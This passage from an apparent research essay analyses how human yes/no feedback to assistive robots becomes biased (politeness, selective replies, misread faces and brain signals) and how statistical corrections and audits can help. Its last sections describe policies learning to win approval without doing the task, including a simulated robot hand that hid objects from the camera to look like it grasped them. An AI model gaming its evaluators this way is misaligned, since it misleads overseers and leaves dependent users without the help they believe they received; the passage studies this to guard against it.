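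If the robot did as well in the atrium as in the laboratory, about 155 of the 163 labelled actions were successes, and visitors wrongly marked at least 60 of them as failures. The totals are also consistent with every visitor being right and the robot's success rate falling from 95 to 58 percent. But if visitor error explains any of the gap, the visitors were too harsh, whereas one would expect strangers to be polite and so too lenient.

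Some evidence suggests that the visitors were not pressing buttons at random. Short and colleagues used the visitors' labels to model what the robot's sensors register during successes and failures. Actions that visitors had called failures scored 0.59 on average against the failure model and 0.01 against the success model, and those they had called successes showed a similar separation. But the models learned from these same labels, so the scores would also separate if all the visitors had made the same mistake.

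### Who answers, and after what

Short and colleagues noticed that people often kept giving feedback until the robot failed a step or could not plan a movement, and then some or all of the group left. This could distort the labels if people leave without reporting the failure.

If a robot succeeds at 70 percent of its steps and each visitor leaves at the first failure, the average visitor sees 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, successes before leaving. If every visitor presses the red button to mark the failure, the log has 2.33 successes per failure, which gives the correct success rate of 70 percent. If only half press it, the apparent success rate is 2.33/2.83, or 82 percent, and if nobody does, the log has only successes. Early departures always reduce the number of labels, but in this example they bias the success rate only when some visitors leave without pressing the button.

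Someone who stays with the machine can cause the same bias by answering selectively. Suppose that 70 percent of tasks succeed, and that people reply after 40 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures. In 1,000 tasks, they reply to 280 successes and 30 failures, so 90 percent of replies concern successes. The general rule is easiest to write in odds. If p is the true success rate, and r₁ and r₀ are the response rates after success and failure, then among the replies:

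odds of success = p/(1 − p) × r₁/r₀

In this example, the true odds of 7 to 3 become 28 to 3. The overall response rate is 31 percent, close to the figure in SAIL, and a developer who knew only that rate could not tell that the odds were distorted. A response rate of 2 percent would do less harm if people were equally likely to answer after successes and failures, because r₁/r₀ would be 1.

The bias can arise even when every reply is truthful. In the example, the developer would think the machine succeeded 90 percent of the time and would have only 30 of the 300 failures to learn from. Imitating only the affirmed episodes would still be fairly safe, because every yes is true. But the developer would see little reason to improve the machine.

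The bias reverses if people respond mainly when something goes wrong. With the two response rates swapped, people respond to 70 successes and 120 failures, so 37 percent of responses concern successes. This may be more likely at home. A visitor to an atrium loses nothing by walking away from a failed robot, but a woman whose medicine is out of reach has to do something about it. If the cup is in the right place, she can take her tablet without responding.

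Some users may do both. The man with the speech implant corrects small mistakes but rarely corrects a sentence that is completely garbled. If a user reports only the smaller failures, even a log full of complaints can make a machine look better than it is.

### Courtesy towards machines and the people behind them

People who do answer may be polite rather than truthful. In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass and colleagues (1999) note that an interviewer who asks about herself gets more positive and less varied answers than someone else who asks the same question about her. They wanted to know whether the same happens when a computer asks about its own performance. A robot arm that asks "Is that right?" about a cup it has just delivered is also asking about its own performance.

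In one experiment, students worked through 20 facts about American culture with a computer tutor and then took a test. The tutor marked the test and praised its own teaching. Some students then rated the tutor on the computer they had been using, and others rated it on an identical computer in the next room. With about ten students in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one.

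In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people, using the original scripts, and found an average of 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a machine socially only while that kind of machine is new to them. In the early 1990s, few people had encountered a computer that commented on their work.

Heyselaar also considers the possibility that people today assume all computers are connected, and so may have been polite in both rooms. Both new averages are close to the higher of the two original ones, as we would expect if this were true. But students in different countries, thirty years apart, may also use a rating scale differently.

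Robots are newer to most people than desktop computers, so some politeness towards them may remain, but it seems weaker than politeness towards people. In *One size fits all?*, researchers tried to adapt a psychological test of considerate behaviour for use with robots. Participants did not treat the robots as considerately as people treat each other, even after the researchers changed the setting and materials to suit robots.

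Courtesy towards the people behind a machine is better documented. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *Yours is Better!*, interviewed 450 men in Bangalore who were either university students or auto rickshaw drivers. In one experiment, they played the same video clip on two identical phones, and the interviewer mentioned that one phone used her new video player. Of 200 men, 103 preferred her phone, 41 preferred the other, and 56 saw no difference. The effect was largest when a foreign interviewer with a translator questioned the drivers, who preferred her phone by 35 to 7.

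The researchers then made one clip visibly worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. Each figure in the table is the number of men, out of a separate group of 50, who said they preferred the worse clip.

| | Interviewer linked to neither clip | Local interviewer linked to worse clip | Foreign interviewer linked to worse clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickshaw drivers | 4 | 18 | 27 |
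| Students | 1 | not tested | 10 |

Only 4 of 50 drivers chose the worse clip when it had no link to the interviewer, so they could evidently tell the clips apart. More than half chose it when they thought a foreign researcher had worked on it. Dell and colleagues attribute the gap between groups partly to social status, but with a translator present, the drivers were also facing two people instead of one.

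An engineer who has just installed a robot arm, or a therapist who recommended it, could have a similar effect on the person in the bed. Dell and colleagues cite a study of Indonesian health centres in which patients' reluctance to criticise made it hard for government workers to collect useful data on satisfaction. However, the men in Bangalore lost nothing by praising a bad video, whereas a woman who falsely approves a misplaced cup may have to go without her medicine.

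If the presence of a person asking distorts users' answers, removing that person should help. Chang and Krosnick (2010) randomly assigned people to answer survey questions either on a computer or over an intercom to an interviewer. Those using the computer gave fewer answers that seemed meant to make a good impression. This result favours collecting labels with a button when no staff are in the room, as SAIL did, over having an engineer ask users for feedback.

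A robot's manners can affect ratings too. *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction* describes experiments in which older and younger adults met robots with several levels of politeness. People reported more enjoyment, satisfaction and trust with the politest behaviour, and more older than younger adults trusted it. A polite arm might therefore receive more affirmations than a blunt one for the same delivery. The robot in SAIL said "Great!" or "Oh no!" when it received feedback, and hearing "Oh no!" could make a kind person hesitate to report another failure.

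None of these experiments involved disabled people at home judging a machine they relied on. Dependence might make such users more reluctant to complain, or their needs might make them less tolerant of failure, and we can't tell from results with students and drivers which effect is stronger. Users may also give a false yes for reasons other than courtesy. Sophie's teachers favoured positive messages from the start, apparently in part to encourage her, and some users may mislabel on purpose.

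### People are stricter with better robots

A user's error rates can change as the machine improves, so measuring them once may not be enough to allow for them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants could take hold of the arm and guide it when they thought it was going wrong. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that each success would earn them more money, but the arm was actually following a script. It was on course to succeed in 25 percent of its 64 attempts for half the participants, and in 75 percent for the other half.

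The researchers expected people to trust the better robot and so overlook more of its mistakes. They found the reverse.

| | Weak robot (25% success) | Strong robot (75% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people interrupted | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected a lot from the strong robot and stepped in at any sign of trouble, but gave the weak one the benefit of the doubt. The timing of corrections fits this. When the robot's movements made its goal clear early, people on average corrected the strong robot with 16 percent of its path left but the weak one with only 4 percent left, which will sometimes be too late.

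Participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which is the opposite of what fatigue would cause. Fatigue was another possible explanation because the weak robot needed 48 corrections and the strong one only 16.

This is policy-dependent error, in which the rate of wrong labels changes with how the machine behaves. It could affect Gao and colleagues' typing aid if users tolerate more errors from a bad interface to save themselves effort. Wang and colleagues' results suggest a similar pattern, although the reason seems to be what people expected of the robot rather than the effort of correcting it. Unlike the button presses in CerealBar, these results also give some support to COACH's assumption that people judge a learner by its current level.

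Many systems treat the absence of a correction as approval, but the reliability of this signal depends heavily on the robot's quality. With the weak robot, an average participant failed to correct 5.4 of 48 failures and left 15.7 of 16 successes alone, so about 26 percent of the uncorrected attempts were heading for failure. The same calculation for the strong robot gives 1 percent.

Wang and colleagues report very different figures for this share, 4.1 percent for the weak robot and 7.1 percent for the strong one. They advise against reading silence as approval when a robot is highly competent. But their figures do not seem compatible with the error rates they report and the number of failures they programmed. If the error rates are right, silence was much better evidence of success with the strong robot than with the weak one.

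The researchers also varied how easy it was to tell where the arm was going. Some movements were short and direct, some exaggerated the direction of the goal, and some first headed towards the wrong hole. The type of movement made no significant difference to how accurately people judged whether to step in. With only ten people for each combination of skill and movement, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

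The study measured physical corrections rather than spoken affirmations, and its participants had nothing to do but watch. A user at home who is reading or talking to someone may miss far more than 11 percent of failures.

### What the user cannot see or remember

Customers in the mock restaurant apparently let seven of 15 wrong orders pass, but the published totals do not show how many missed the mistake and how many noticed it but were unwilling to press the button. A designer could help the first group by giving them a better view of the tray, but would need a different solution for the second.

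Some failures do not show up in any single episode. Suppose the arm receives a new policy overnight and places the cup perfectly the next morning. The woman is right to say yes, but the new policy may be worse than the old one at opening the fridge, and she will not find that out until the afternoon.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested how well people can judge such changes. Their 280 participants watched an agent move around a small grid, where its task was to collect blue and green balls and avoid red balls and lava. Participants corrected its actions over five rounds. After each round, the system proposed an update, choosing from a set of ready-made policies the one that best matched the corrections so far.

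These updates often failed to improve the agent. In a group whose agent accepted every update automatically, 74 percent of updates improved the score on the board where the person had given feedback, but only 65 percent improved the average score over 18 boards. The other participants were warned that updates could make the agent worse, then saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep.

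When an update lowered the average score, people who saw both policies on the familiar feedback board made the right choice 42.0 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. They may have read the board correctly, since a policy can do well on one board and badly on most others. People who instead saw the board where the two policies' scores differed most were right 72.7 percent of the time.

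Even so, the people who saw the familiar board were more likely to say the demonstration helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent. So a user can feel well informed about an update and still approve a harmful one.

Solomon and colleagues could find the most revealing board because they had defined the scores themselves. A home robot's developer would already need to know what a user values to pick the tasks on which two policies differ most for her. The developer could at least show her a few tasks other than the one she has just corrected.

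Participants in the study also didn't have to remember anything, because they saw both policies on the screen at once. At home, a user has to compare today's robot with her memory of last week's. Any label collected hours after the event also relies on memory, and by then she may have forgotten which of several deliveries the question is about.

### Misread nods, faces and brain signals

A truthful reaction can become a false label if software misreads it, and faces are much harder to read than buttons. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. Participants had reason to care about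 the taxi's score because their pay depended on it. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

To find out how much they could tell from the faces, six of the researchers watched the recordings with the events disguised as coloured shapes and tried to rank the three kinds of event from best to worst. Cui and colleagues scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guessing. With no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. The six averaged a τ of 0.209, which means about 60 percent of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best reached 78 percent, and one did worse than chance.

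A neural network trained on features of people's faces and heads, including nods, did significantly better than guessing. When ten new people watched a taxi that learned from their reactions as it drove, the taxi scored above a random policy in nine of the ten sessions. In another test, combining the reactions of 14 people to rank recordings of a robot sorting rubbish gave a rank correlation (τ) of 0.70. Combining reactions averages out much of the individual variation, but a robot in someone's bedroom usually has only one person's reactions to learn from.

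These scores draw on many reactions over a whole episode or group of people, so they do not show how often a program would misread a single nod. The viewers also sat alone and watched the screen, whereas a woman who frowns as the cup arrives may be frowning at something on the radio. Cui and colleagues warn that their method may work worse for people who are poorly represented in its training data. Those people could easily include anyone whose illness has weakened their facial muscles or makes their head shake.

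Brain signals are an alternative to facial expressions. When someone notices an error, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic response called an error-related potential. It is involuntary, so it might reveal a failure that the person was too polite to mention. But researchers usually evoke it by having a robot do something unexpected, and a movement may surprise a user even if she does not mind it.

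*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used signals recorded from 12 people as they watched a real robot make mistakes. A decoder classified the signals correctly 70 to 90 percent of the time for most people, but did barely better than chance for some. The reward combined 1 minus the decoder's estimated probability of an error with rewards for finishing a task and penalties for collisions. A simulated arm trained with this reward learned to carry a can past obstacles.

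Late in training, arms that received the brain-based reward succeeded in 39 percent of test episodes, compared with none for arms without it and 54 percent for arms with a detailed reward written by the researchers. A mediocre decoder can therefore still help a robot learn. But the software replayed old recordings from the 12 people, who never saw this arm, so the experiment does not show whether people watching it would have produced useful signals.

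*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports similar gains for a seven-jointed robot arm reaching around obstacles. The size of the gain depended on how heavily the researchers weighted the brain signals relative to the task's own reward, so a developer would have to tune that weight.

The software's misreadings add to the user's own mistakes. In the medicine-cup example, the woman answers after all 1,000 deliveries. She says yes 820 times, 60 of them after failures, and no 180 times, 40 of them after successes. If the software reads each answer correctly 90 percent of the time, it records 756 yeses, 68 of them for failures, and 244 noes, 112 of them for successes.

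| | Software reads every answer correctly | 90% correct | 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded yeses that follow a failure | 7% | 9% | 11% |
| Recorded noes that follow a success | 22% | 46% | 60% |

The recorded yeses are fairly reliable because the user says yes so often that a few misread noes make little difference. She says no much less often, so misread yeses soon outnumber the real noes. If the software interprets 80 percent of her answers correctly, a developer who trains the robot arm to avoid whatever gets a no will, more often than not, be training it to avoid deliveries that succeeded.

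## What statistical correction can repair

Errors in affirmations are easiest to correct if each user makes them at a constant rate. Suppose the woman with the medicine cup keeps her yes-rates of a = 0.95 and b = 0.30 however well or badly the arm is doing. If the arm succeeds at rate s, her overall yes-rate q is

q = b + (a − b)s = 0.30 + 0.65s

Because q rises with s, a better policy still gets more yeses. A policy that succeeds 80 percent of the time gets a yes 82 percent of the time, and one that succeeds 70 percent of the time gets a yes 75.5 percent of the time. Given enough episodes, a developer who keeps the policy with the higher yes rate will therefore keep the better one. But the 10-point gap in success rates becomes a 6.5-point gap in yes rates, which is harder to distinguish from chance.

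If the software misreads one reply in ten, the gap a − b shrinks further, from 0.65 to 0.52. The recorded yes-rate after success becomes 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, and the rate after failure becomes 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.34.

| | True outcomes | Her answers | Her answers, one in ten misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded successes or yeses, better policy | 80% | 82% | 75.6% |
| Recorded successes or yeses, worse policy | 70% | 75.5% | 70.4% |
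| Episodes needed per policy | 290 | 620 | 1,140 |

The last row gives the number of episodes a developer would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5 percent significance level. Her errors roughly double the number, and the software's errors nearly double it again. If she asks for ten things a day, collecting 620 episodes takes two months for each policy.

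Training can also work despite constant error rates. Reinforcement learning on her answers follows the slope of q, which is 0.65 times the slope of s, so on average each update is in the right direction but smaller. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) reports simulations in which a teacher's feedback was wrong with a fixed probability. Learning converged fully at error rates below 50 percent, but not at 50 percent or above. When the two kinds of error have different rates, a must be larger than b. For example, a user who approves 60 percent of failures still provides useful feedback if she approves 95 percent of successes.

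A developer who knows a and b can also recover the success rate:

s = (q − b)/(a − b)

If she says yes to 755 of 1,000 deliveries, s is 0.455/0.65 = 0.70. Dividing by 0.65 increases the margin of error from 2.7 points on the yes-rate to 4.1 points on the success rate.

This calculation gives the number of false yeses but does not identify them. Of the 755 affirmed deliveries, 665 succeeded and 90 failed, so if a developer trains the arm to imitate all of them, about 12 percent of its examples will be failures. If the new policy reproduced the affirmed episodes exactly, it would succeed 88 percent of the time, and a second round of affirmation and training would raise that to 96 percent. Each round multiplies the odds of success by a/b, or about 3.2. But this works only if she accepts every kind of failure equally often.

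### Correcting the loss

A developer may also want to train a success detector on her answers. Training reduces the detector's loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the labels. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) shows how to change the loss so that the effects of wrong labels cancel out on average. The paper assumes class-conditional noise, in which the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true answer, as it does here with a and b fixed.

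Let L₁ be the detector's loss on an episode if the correct label is success, and L₀ its loss if the correct label is failure. The corrected losses are:

- after a yes, [(1 − b)L₁ − (1 − a)L₀]/(a − b), or about 1.08 L₁ − 0.08 L₀
- after a no, [aL₀ − bL₁]/(a − b), or about 1.46 L₀ − 0.46 L₁

A successful delivery gets the first loss 95 percent of the time and the second 5 percent, which averages to exactly L₁, and a failed delivery averages to L₀. Over many episodes, the developer gets the same total loss as with true labels, without finding out which labels were wrong.

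Natarajan and colleagues also describe a simpler method that keeps the ordinary loss but weights the two labels differently. When an episode is equally likely to have succeeded or failed, the chance that this woman says yes is 62.5 percent, halfway between 30 and 95. A model that predicts her answers should therefore count an episode as a success only when the predicted chance of a yes is higher than that. Giving each no 1.67 times the weight of a yes (0.625/0.375) has the same effect.

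Both methods need more data as a − b shrinks. On an artificial data set, Natarajan and colleagues flipped 40 percent of the labels in each class, and their corrected classifier got 98.5 percent of cases right. The same method did worse on real data. On a benchmark called Heart, with 270 cases, it got 84 percent right when 30 percent of positive labels and 10 percent of negative labels were wrong. With 40 percent of both wrong, it got 57 percent right, hardly better than always choosing the larger class.

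Large neural networks pose another problem. As *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out, the corrected loss can be negative even if the original never is. With the usual logarithmic loss, L₁ grows without limit as a detector becomes certain that an episode failed. After a no, the corrected loss subtracts 0.46 times L₁, so a network that memorises the noes can keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain that those episodes failed. This certainty would raise the average loss over many episodes if the network treated them alike, but a network that has memorised each one separately avoids that increase.

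The more basic limitation is that b has to be the same for every kind of failure. Suppose one failure in six leaves the cup by the lamp, where she accepts it 95 percent of the time because she can just about reach it. She accepts other failures 17 percent of the time, so b, her average over all failures, is still 0.30. The same correction turns a reward y, which is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, into (y − b)/(a − b). Cups by the lamp then get an average corrected reward of (0.95 − 0.30)/0.65 = 1, the same as a success.

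*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies errors that vary from case to case in this way. A developer needs more than two numbers to correct them. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes a correction that uses the error rates for each case. For the arm, the developer would need to know how often she accepts cups by the lamp, cups on the floor and cups on their side.

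### Estimating the error rates with an audit

We cannot determine a and b from her answers alone. A yes-rate of 75.5 percent fits a = 0.95, b = 0.30 and a success rate of 70 percent. It also fits a = 1, b = 0.51 and a success rate of 50 percent, or a = 0.80, b = 0.50 and a success rate of 85 percent. Collecting more answers would make the estimated yes-rate more precise but would not help us choose among these explanations. Trying another policy adds one more yes-rate but also one more unknown success rate.

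Some methods estimate error rates directly from noisy labels, as *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) notes, but they need further assumptions. Natarajan and colleagues mention work by Scott and colleagues that relies on "mutual irreducibility". For the cup, this roughly requires that some recordings could only come from a success and others only from a failure. A cup on the floor is certainly a failure, so a developer could estimate b from how often the user says yes in such episodes. But a user who refuses cups on the floor may accept cups wrongly placed by the lamp, which would make this estimate too low.

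An audit is more dependable. The developer picks a random sample of episodes and asks a better-informed judge, perhaps a carer who was in the room, whether each delivery succeeded. Sampling the yeses and noes separately gives the audit enough of both. Suppose the carer checks 100 of the 755 yeses and finds 12 failures, then checks 100 of the 245 noes and finds 86 failures. Scaled up, this gives about 91 failures with a yes and 211 with a no, so b is 91/302, or 0.30. The same calculation for successes gives a = 0.95.

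Two hundred checks still leave b quite uncertain. The true share of failures among the yeses could easily be 6 or 18 percent instead of 12, which would put b anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.40. Most of the uncertainty comes from the yeses, so the developer should use any further checks on them.

Wrong error rates affect an estimated success rate more than they affect classification accuracy. When Natarajan and colleagues gave their methods error rates that were off by 10 to 40 percentage points, classification accuracy usually changed little. In their main experiments, they chose the rates that gave the best accuracy on held-out noisy data instead of using known rates. But when estimating a success rate, if the developer believes b is 0.20 and it is really 0.30, the formula gives 74 percent for the arm that succeeds 70 percent of the time.

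The audit's accuracy also depends on its judge. Cases that an outsider cannot decide were common in Chen's videos from robot owners. If an auditor drops such cases, and they are also the ones a user is most inclined to let pass, the audit will underestimate b.

An audit measures the current policy's success rate without a correction formula. Knowing a and b lets the developer evaluate later policies from the user's answers alone, provided that these rates have not changed.

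### Weighting the replies that arrive

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for missing replies by weighting each reply received by 1 divided by its probability of arriving. Suppose the arm succeeds at 90 percent of 500 morning deliveries and 50 percent of 500 night deliveries, when the light is poor. The woman answers truthfully, but only after 80 percent of morning deliveries and 20 percent of night ones. In her 500 replies, she reports 360 successes in the morning and 50 at night, an apparent success rate of 82 percent.

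Each morning reply gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each night reply gets 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted successes are 450 for mornings and 250 for nights, which gives the correct estimate of 70 percent. The method works here because the log records the time of every delivery, answered or not, so the developer can estimate how often she replies at each time. Weighting reduces precision, since the 500 weighted replies contain about as much information as 320 equally weighted ones.

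The correction fails if, among deliveries at the same time of day, she is more likely to answer after a success. In the earlier example, where 40 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures got a reply, weights of 2.5 and 10 would turn the 280 and 30 replies into the correct 700 successes and 300 failures. But nobody could calculate those weights from the log, because it does not record the outcomes of the 690 unanswered tasks. The success rate could be anywhere from 28 percent, if all of those tasks failed, to 97 percent, if they all succeeded.

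Checking a few of the silent cases narrows this range quickly. If a carer checks a random 50 of the 690 and finds 30 successes, the developer can estimate 280 + 0.6 × 690 = 694 successes in all. The 50 must be chosen truly at random, and the carer has to find out what happened in every one, because unresolved cases would bring back the problem of missing data.

Weighting also cannot help with cases that never get an answer, such as the garbled sentences that the man with the speech implant does not try to repair. Very rare replies cause a milder form of the same problem. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) treats missing labels as a special case of class-conditional noise. For the hearts in Meta's chatbot, b would be zero and a would be the small chance that a good message gets a heart. If half of all messages are good and one good message in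 500 gets a heart, the corrected reward is 500 for each message with a heart and 0 for every other message. The average reward is 0.5, which is correct, but it depends on the tastes of the few people who send hearts.

### Robots trained on simulated mistakes

Researchers who build robots that tolerate bad labels usually test them on simulated people, because a simulation provides the true answer. Many use the scheme from Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, which Dragan co-authored. Their simulated teachers compare two short clips of a robot using a reward that the researchers know, with one flaw added at a time:

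- A stochastic teacher chooses at random, with better odds for the better clip.
- A mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time.
- A myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip.
- Another teacher skips pairs in which neither clip is good enough.
- The last calls two clips equal when their rewards are close.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two walking and two manipulation tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the perfect teacher and with the teachers who skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. Skipping pairs and declaring ties even helped on a difficult task with a four-legged robot.

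The difference between stochastic and mistaken teachers matters for affirmations. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes the stochastic teacher as unreliable mainly on close comparisons, while the mistaken one is equally unreliable on close and easy ones. If a well-placed cup scores 5 points more than a dropped one, a stochastic teacher following the Bradley-Terry formula prefers the dropped cup less than 1 percent of the time, but a mistaken teacher still prefers it 10 percent of the time. A reward model can learn from the stochastic teacher's errors that two results are close, but the mistaken teacher's errors can only mislead it.

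*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) addresses mistaken comparisons between a robot's attempts. The robots use diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a movement. Each comparison rules out the policies that would rank the attempt judged worse higher than the other, so a wrong comparison rules out the policy the person wants. RoDiF therefore allows a policy to conflict with up to a fraction γ of the comparisons. If one of three is wrong, for instance, it accepts any policy that fits at least two.

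Vatsa and colleagues tested this on five simulated manipulation tasks. Each task had several ways to succeed, and they chose one as the preferred way. In the Avoid task, a robot can pass obstacles on the left or right, and the original policy took the preferred left side in 20 percent of attempts. They paired good and bad attempts, reversed a random share of the labels and retrained the policy.

| Attempts in the preferred way | Before training | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
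|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | 20% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| Push blocks | 20% | 68% | 75% | 66% |
| Sort blocks | 23% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
| Align a box | 82% | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Stack blocks | 26% | 52% | 43% | 41% |

Reversed labels did little damage on most tasks, although sorting and stacking had improved much less to begin with. Among the other methods compared, SimPO's rate of acting in the preferred way fell from 43 percent to 9 percent when a fifth of the labels were wrong. CPO's rate stayed at about 70 percent throughout, so RoDiF is not the only method that tolerates random reversals.

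The method is supposed to work without knowledge of how the errors arise, but it requires a rough estimate of how many there are. Vatsa and colleagues found that γ should match or slightly exceed the true share of wrong labels. On the first two tasks in the table, they raised γ as they reversed more labels, and on the other three they kept it at 0.45. A developer with real users would need an audit to choose γ. Once more than half the labels were wrong, the robot learned the opposite preference.

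The way they made the pairs also helped. For the Avoid task, they compared each of 20 good attempts with each of 20 bad ones, which gave 400 comparisons. With 30 percent reversed at random, a good attempt still wins about 14 of its 20 comparisons, and fewer than 2 in 100 would lose most of them. But a user who wrongly approves one delivery mislabels the whole episode, so every comparison built from it would be wrong.

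In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use labels closer to a user's yes, each marking a single clip as good or bad. They want robots to suit different users without a separate policy for each, partly because medical devices such as powered exoskeletons need validation before use. Their method, PREC, sorts users into a few groups and trains one policy per group.

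PREC first learns to represent a robot's movements by predicting how they change its state, without using any labels. It then alternates between assigning each user to the group whose reward model best fits her labels and retraining each reward model mainly on its own group's labels. When PREC assigns a user, small differences between the models add up over many labels. If one group's model gives her actual labels an average probability of 0.7 and another's gives them 0.6, 50 labels are (0.7/0.6)⁵⁰, or more than 2,000, times as likely under the first model. A few random errors will therefore rarely put her in the wrong group, and once she is in the right one, other members' labels help to outweigh those errors.

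The test had 30 scripted users and four simulated walking or running bodies. The users differed in how much weight they gave three qualities, including steady posture and saving energy, and each labelled 50 or 100 clips. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 on a standard measure of how well the groups separate different preferences (the maximum is 1), compared with 0.27 for the best alternative. With two groups, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.64 and 0.62. PREC's policies generally satisfied users better than one policy for everyone or a separate policy for each user.

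Kim and colleagues then added errors adapted from B-Pref, choosing one of the five flaws at random for each label. The advantage largely remained at both error levels, which altered 16 and 28 percent of the labels. At the higher level, even the best possible clip gets a yes only 56 percent of the time under the stochastic flaw. Skipped labels disappear regardless of whether the clip was good. Pooling users effectively corrects both flaws, because random errors by different people tend to cancel. Pooling would not correct a habit that users share. If users all approved cups by the lamp out of politeness, they would look like a group that prefers them there, and PREC would train a policy to match.

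### How real errors compare

The error rates in these tests are realistic. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that people mislabelled 5 to 10 percent of comparisons, which did little harm in most games but significantly hurt learning in Montezuma's Revenge. In *MENTOR* (2024), human and simulated labels disagreed in 10 to 20 percent of cases. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) cites human error rates of 12 to 37 percent from an earlier study.

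But real errors are less evenly spread than simulated ones. Drivers in Bangalore favoured the worse clip mainly when it seemed to belong to the person asking, and visitors to SAIL's robot tended to leave after a failure. Neither RoDiF nor PREC was tested on errors like these. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared simulated labels with labels from a crowd of people on three tasks in which a simulated body learns to stand, walk or run. They found simulated labels a good substitute under some circumstances, and consider them suitable for developing methods. Discarding disputed labels and training only on examples with high agreement between people did not meaningfully improve the results. They also report that people's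 labelling changed over the course of training.

A change of that kind undermines all the corrections above. They take a and b from one set of episodes and apply them to another, which works only if a and b stay the same when the policy changes. The human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affect their preferences, and those beliefs will presumably change as a robot improves. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people let failures pass four times as often with the weak robot as with the strong one.

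A user's b can change even if her habits don't, because b is an average over different kinds of failure. If the arm learns to stop dropping cups but still leaves one in fifteen by the lamp, the woman will say yes 95 percent of the time. A developer who still uses the audited values of 0.95 and 0.30 will calculate a success rate of 100 percent.

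## Whether machines learn to win a yes without doing the task

Suppose a developer has two policies for the robot arm. Policy A succeeds in 80 percent of deliveries, and the woman can usually see when it fails, for instance because the cup is on the floor. Policy B succeeds in only 70 percent, but its failures usually look like successes to her. It may put the right cup in the right place without the tablet, and she can't see into the cup from her pillow. She says yes after 30 percent of A's failures and 80 percent of B's.

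| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 70% |
| Yes-rate after success (a) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Yes-rate after failure (b) | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Deliveries that succeed and get a yes | 76% | 66.5% |
| Deliveries that fail and get a yes | 6% | 24% |
| All deliveries that get a yes | 82% | 90.5% |

B does the task less often but gets more yeses, so training on her answers moves the arm towards B. Correcting for fixed error rates makes B look even better. With the old value of b = 0.30, the formula gives B a success rate of (0.905 − 0.30)/0.65, or 93 percent. More data would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. About 250 deliveries with each policy would usually be enough to show that B gets more yeses, compared with 620 when she accepted both policies' failures equally often. B gets more yeses than A as long as she accepts more than 52 percent of B's failures.

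Learning to win a yes without doing the task is the most damaging form of policy-dependent error. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people accepted fewer failures from the better robot, but the robots followed a script. When developers train a machine on people's approval, the training can raise b, because failures that people accept earn more reward than failures they notice. This can happen without any intention to mislead.

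### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) contains an early example. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots with RLHF, using people's comparisons of short video clips. This worked well for some tasks. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgments, which a person made in less than an hour.

Another robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The judges saw a flat picture from one angle, in which a hand around an object looks much like a hand in front of it. Covering the object is also easier than grasping it, since the hand can be anywhere along the line of sight and the fingers don't have to close on anything. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) classifies the case as an exploit of human perception.

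The researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth and tell a real grasp from an apparent one.

DeepMind (2017) reports a different problem from the same project. If people stopped giving feedback early in training, the reward model had to estimate the value of situations nobody had judged, and it sometimes overestimated it. In one ball game, the program learned to hit the ball back and forth endlessly instead of playing to win the point. Fresh feedback can correct this kind of mistake because a person watching the new behaviour will see that it is wrong. By contrast, more judgments of the robot hand from the same angle would have repeated the original error.

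### Raters who see only part of what happened

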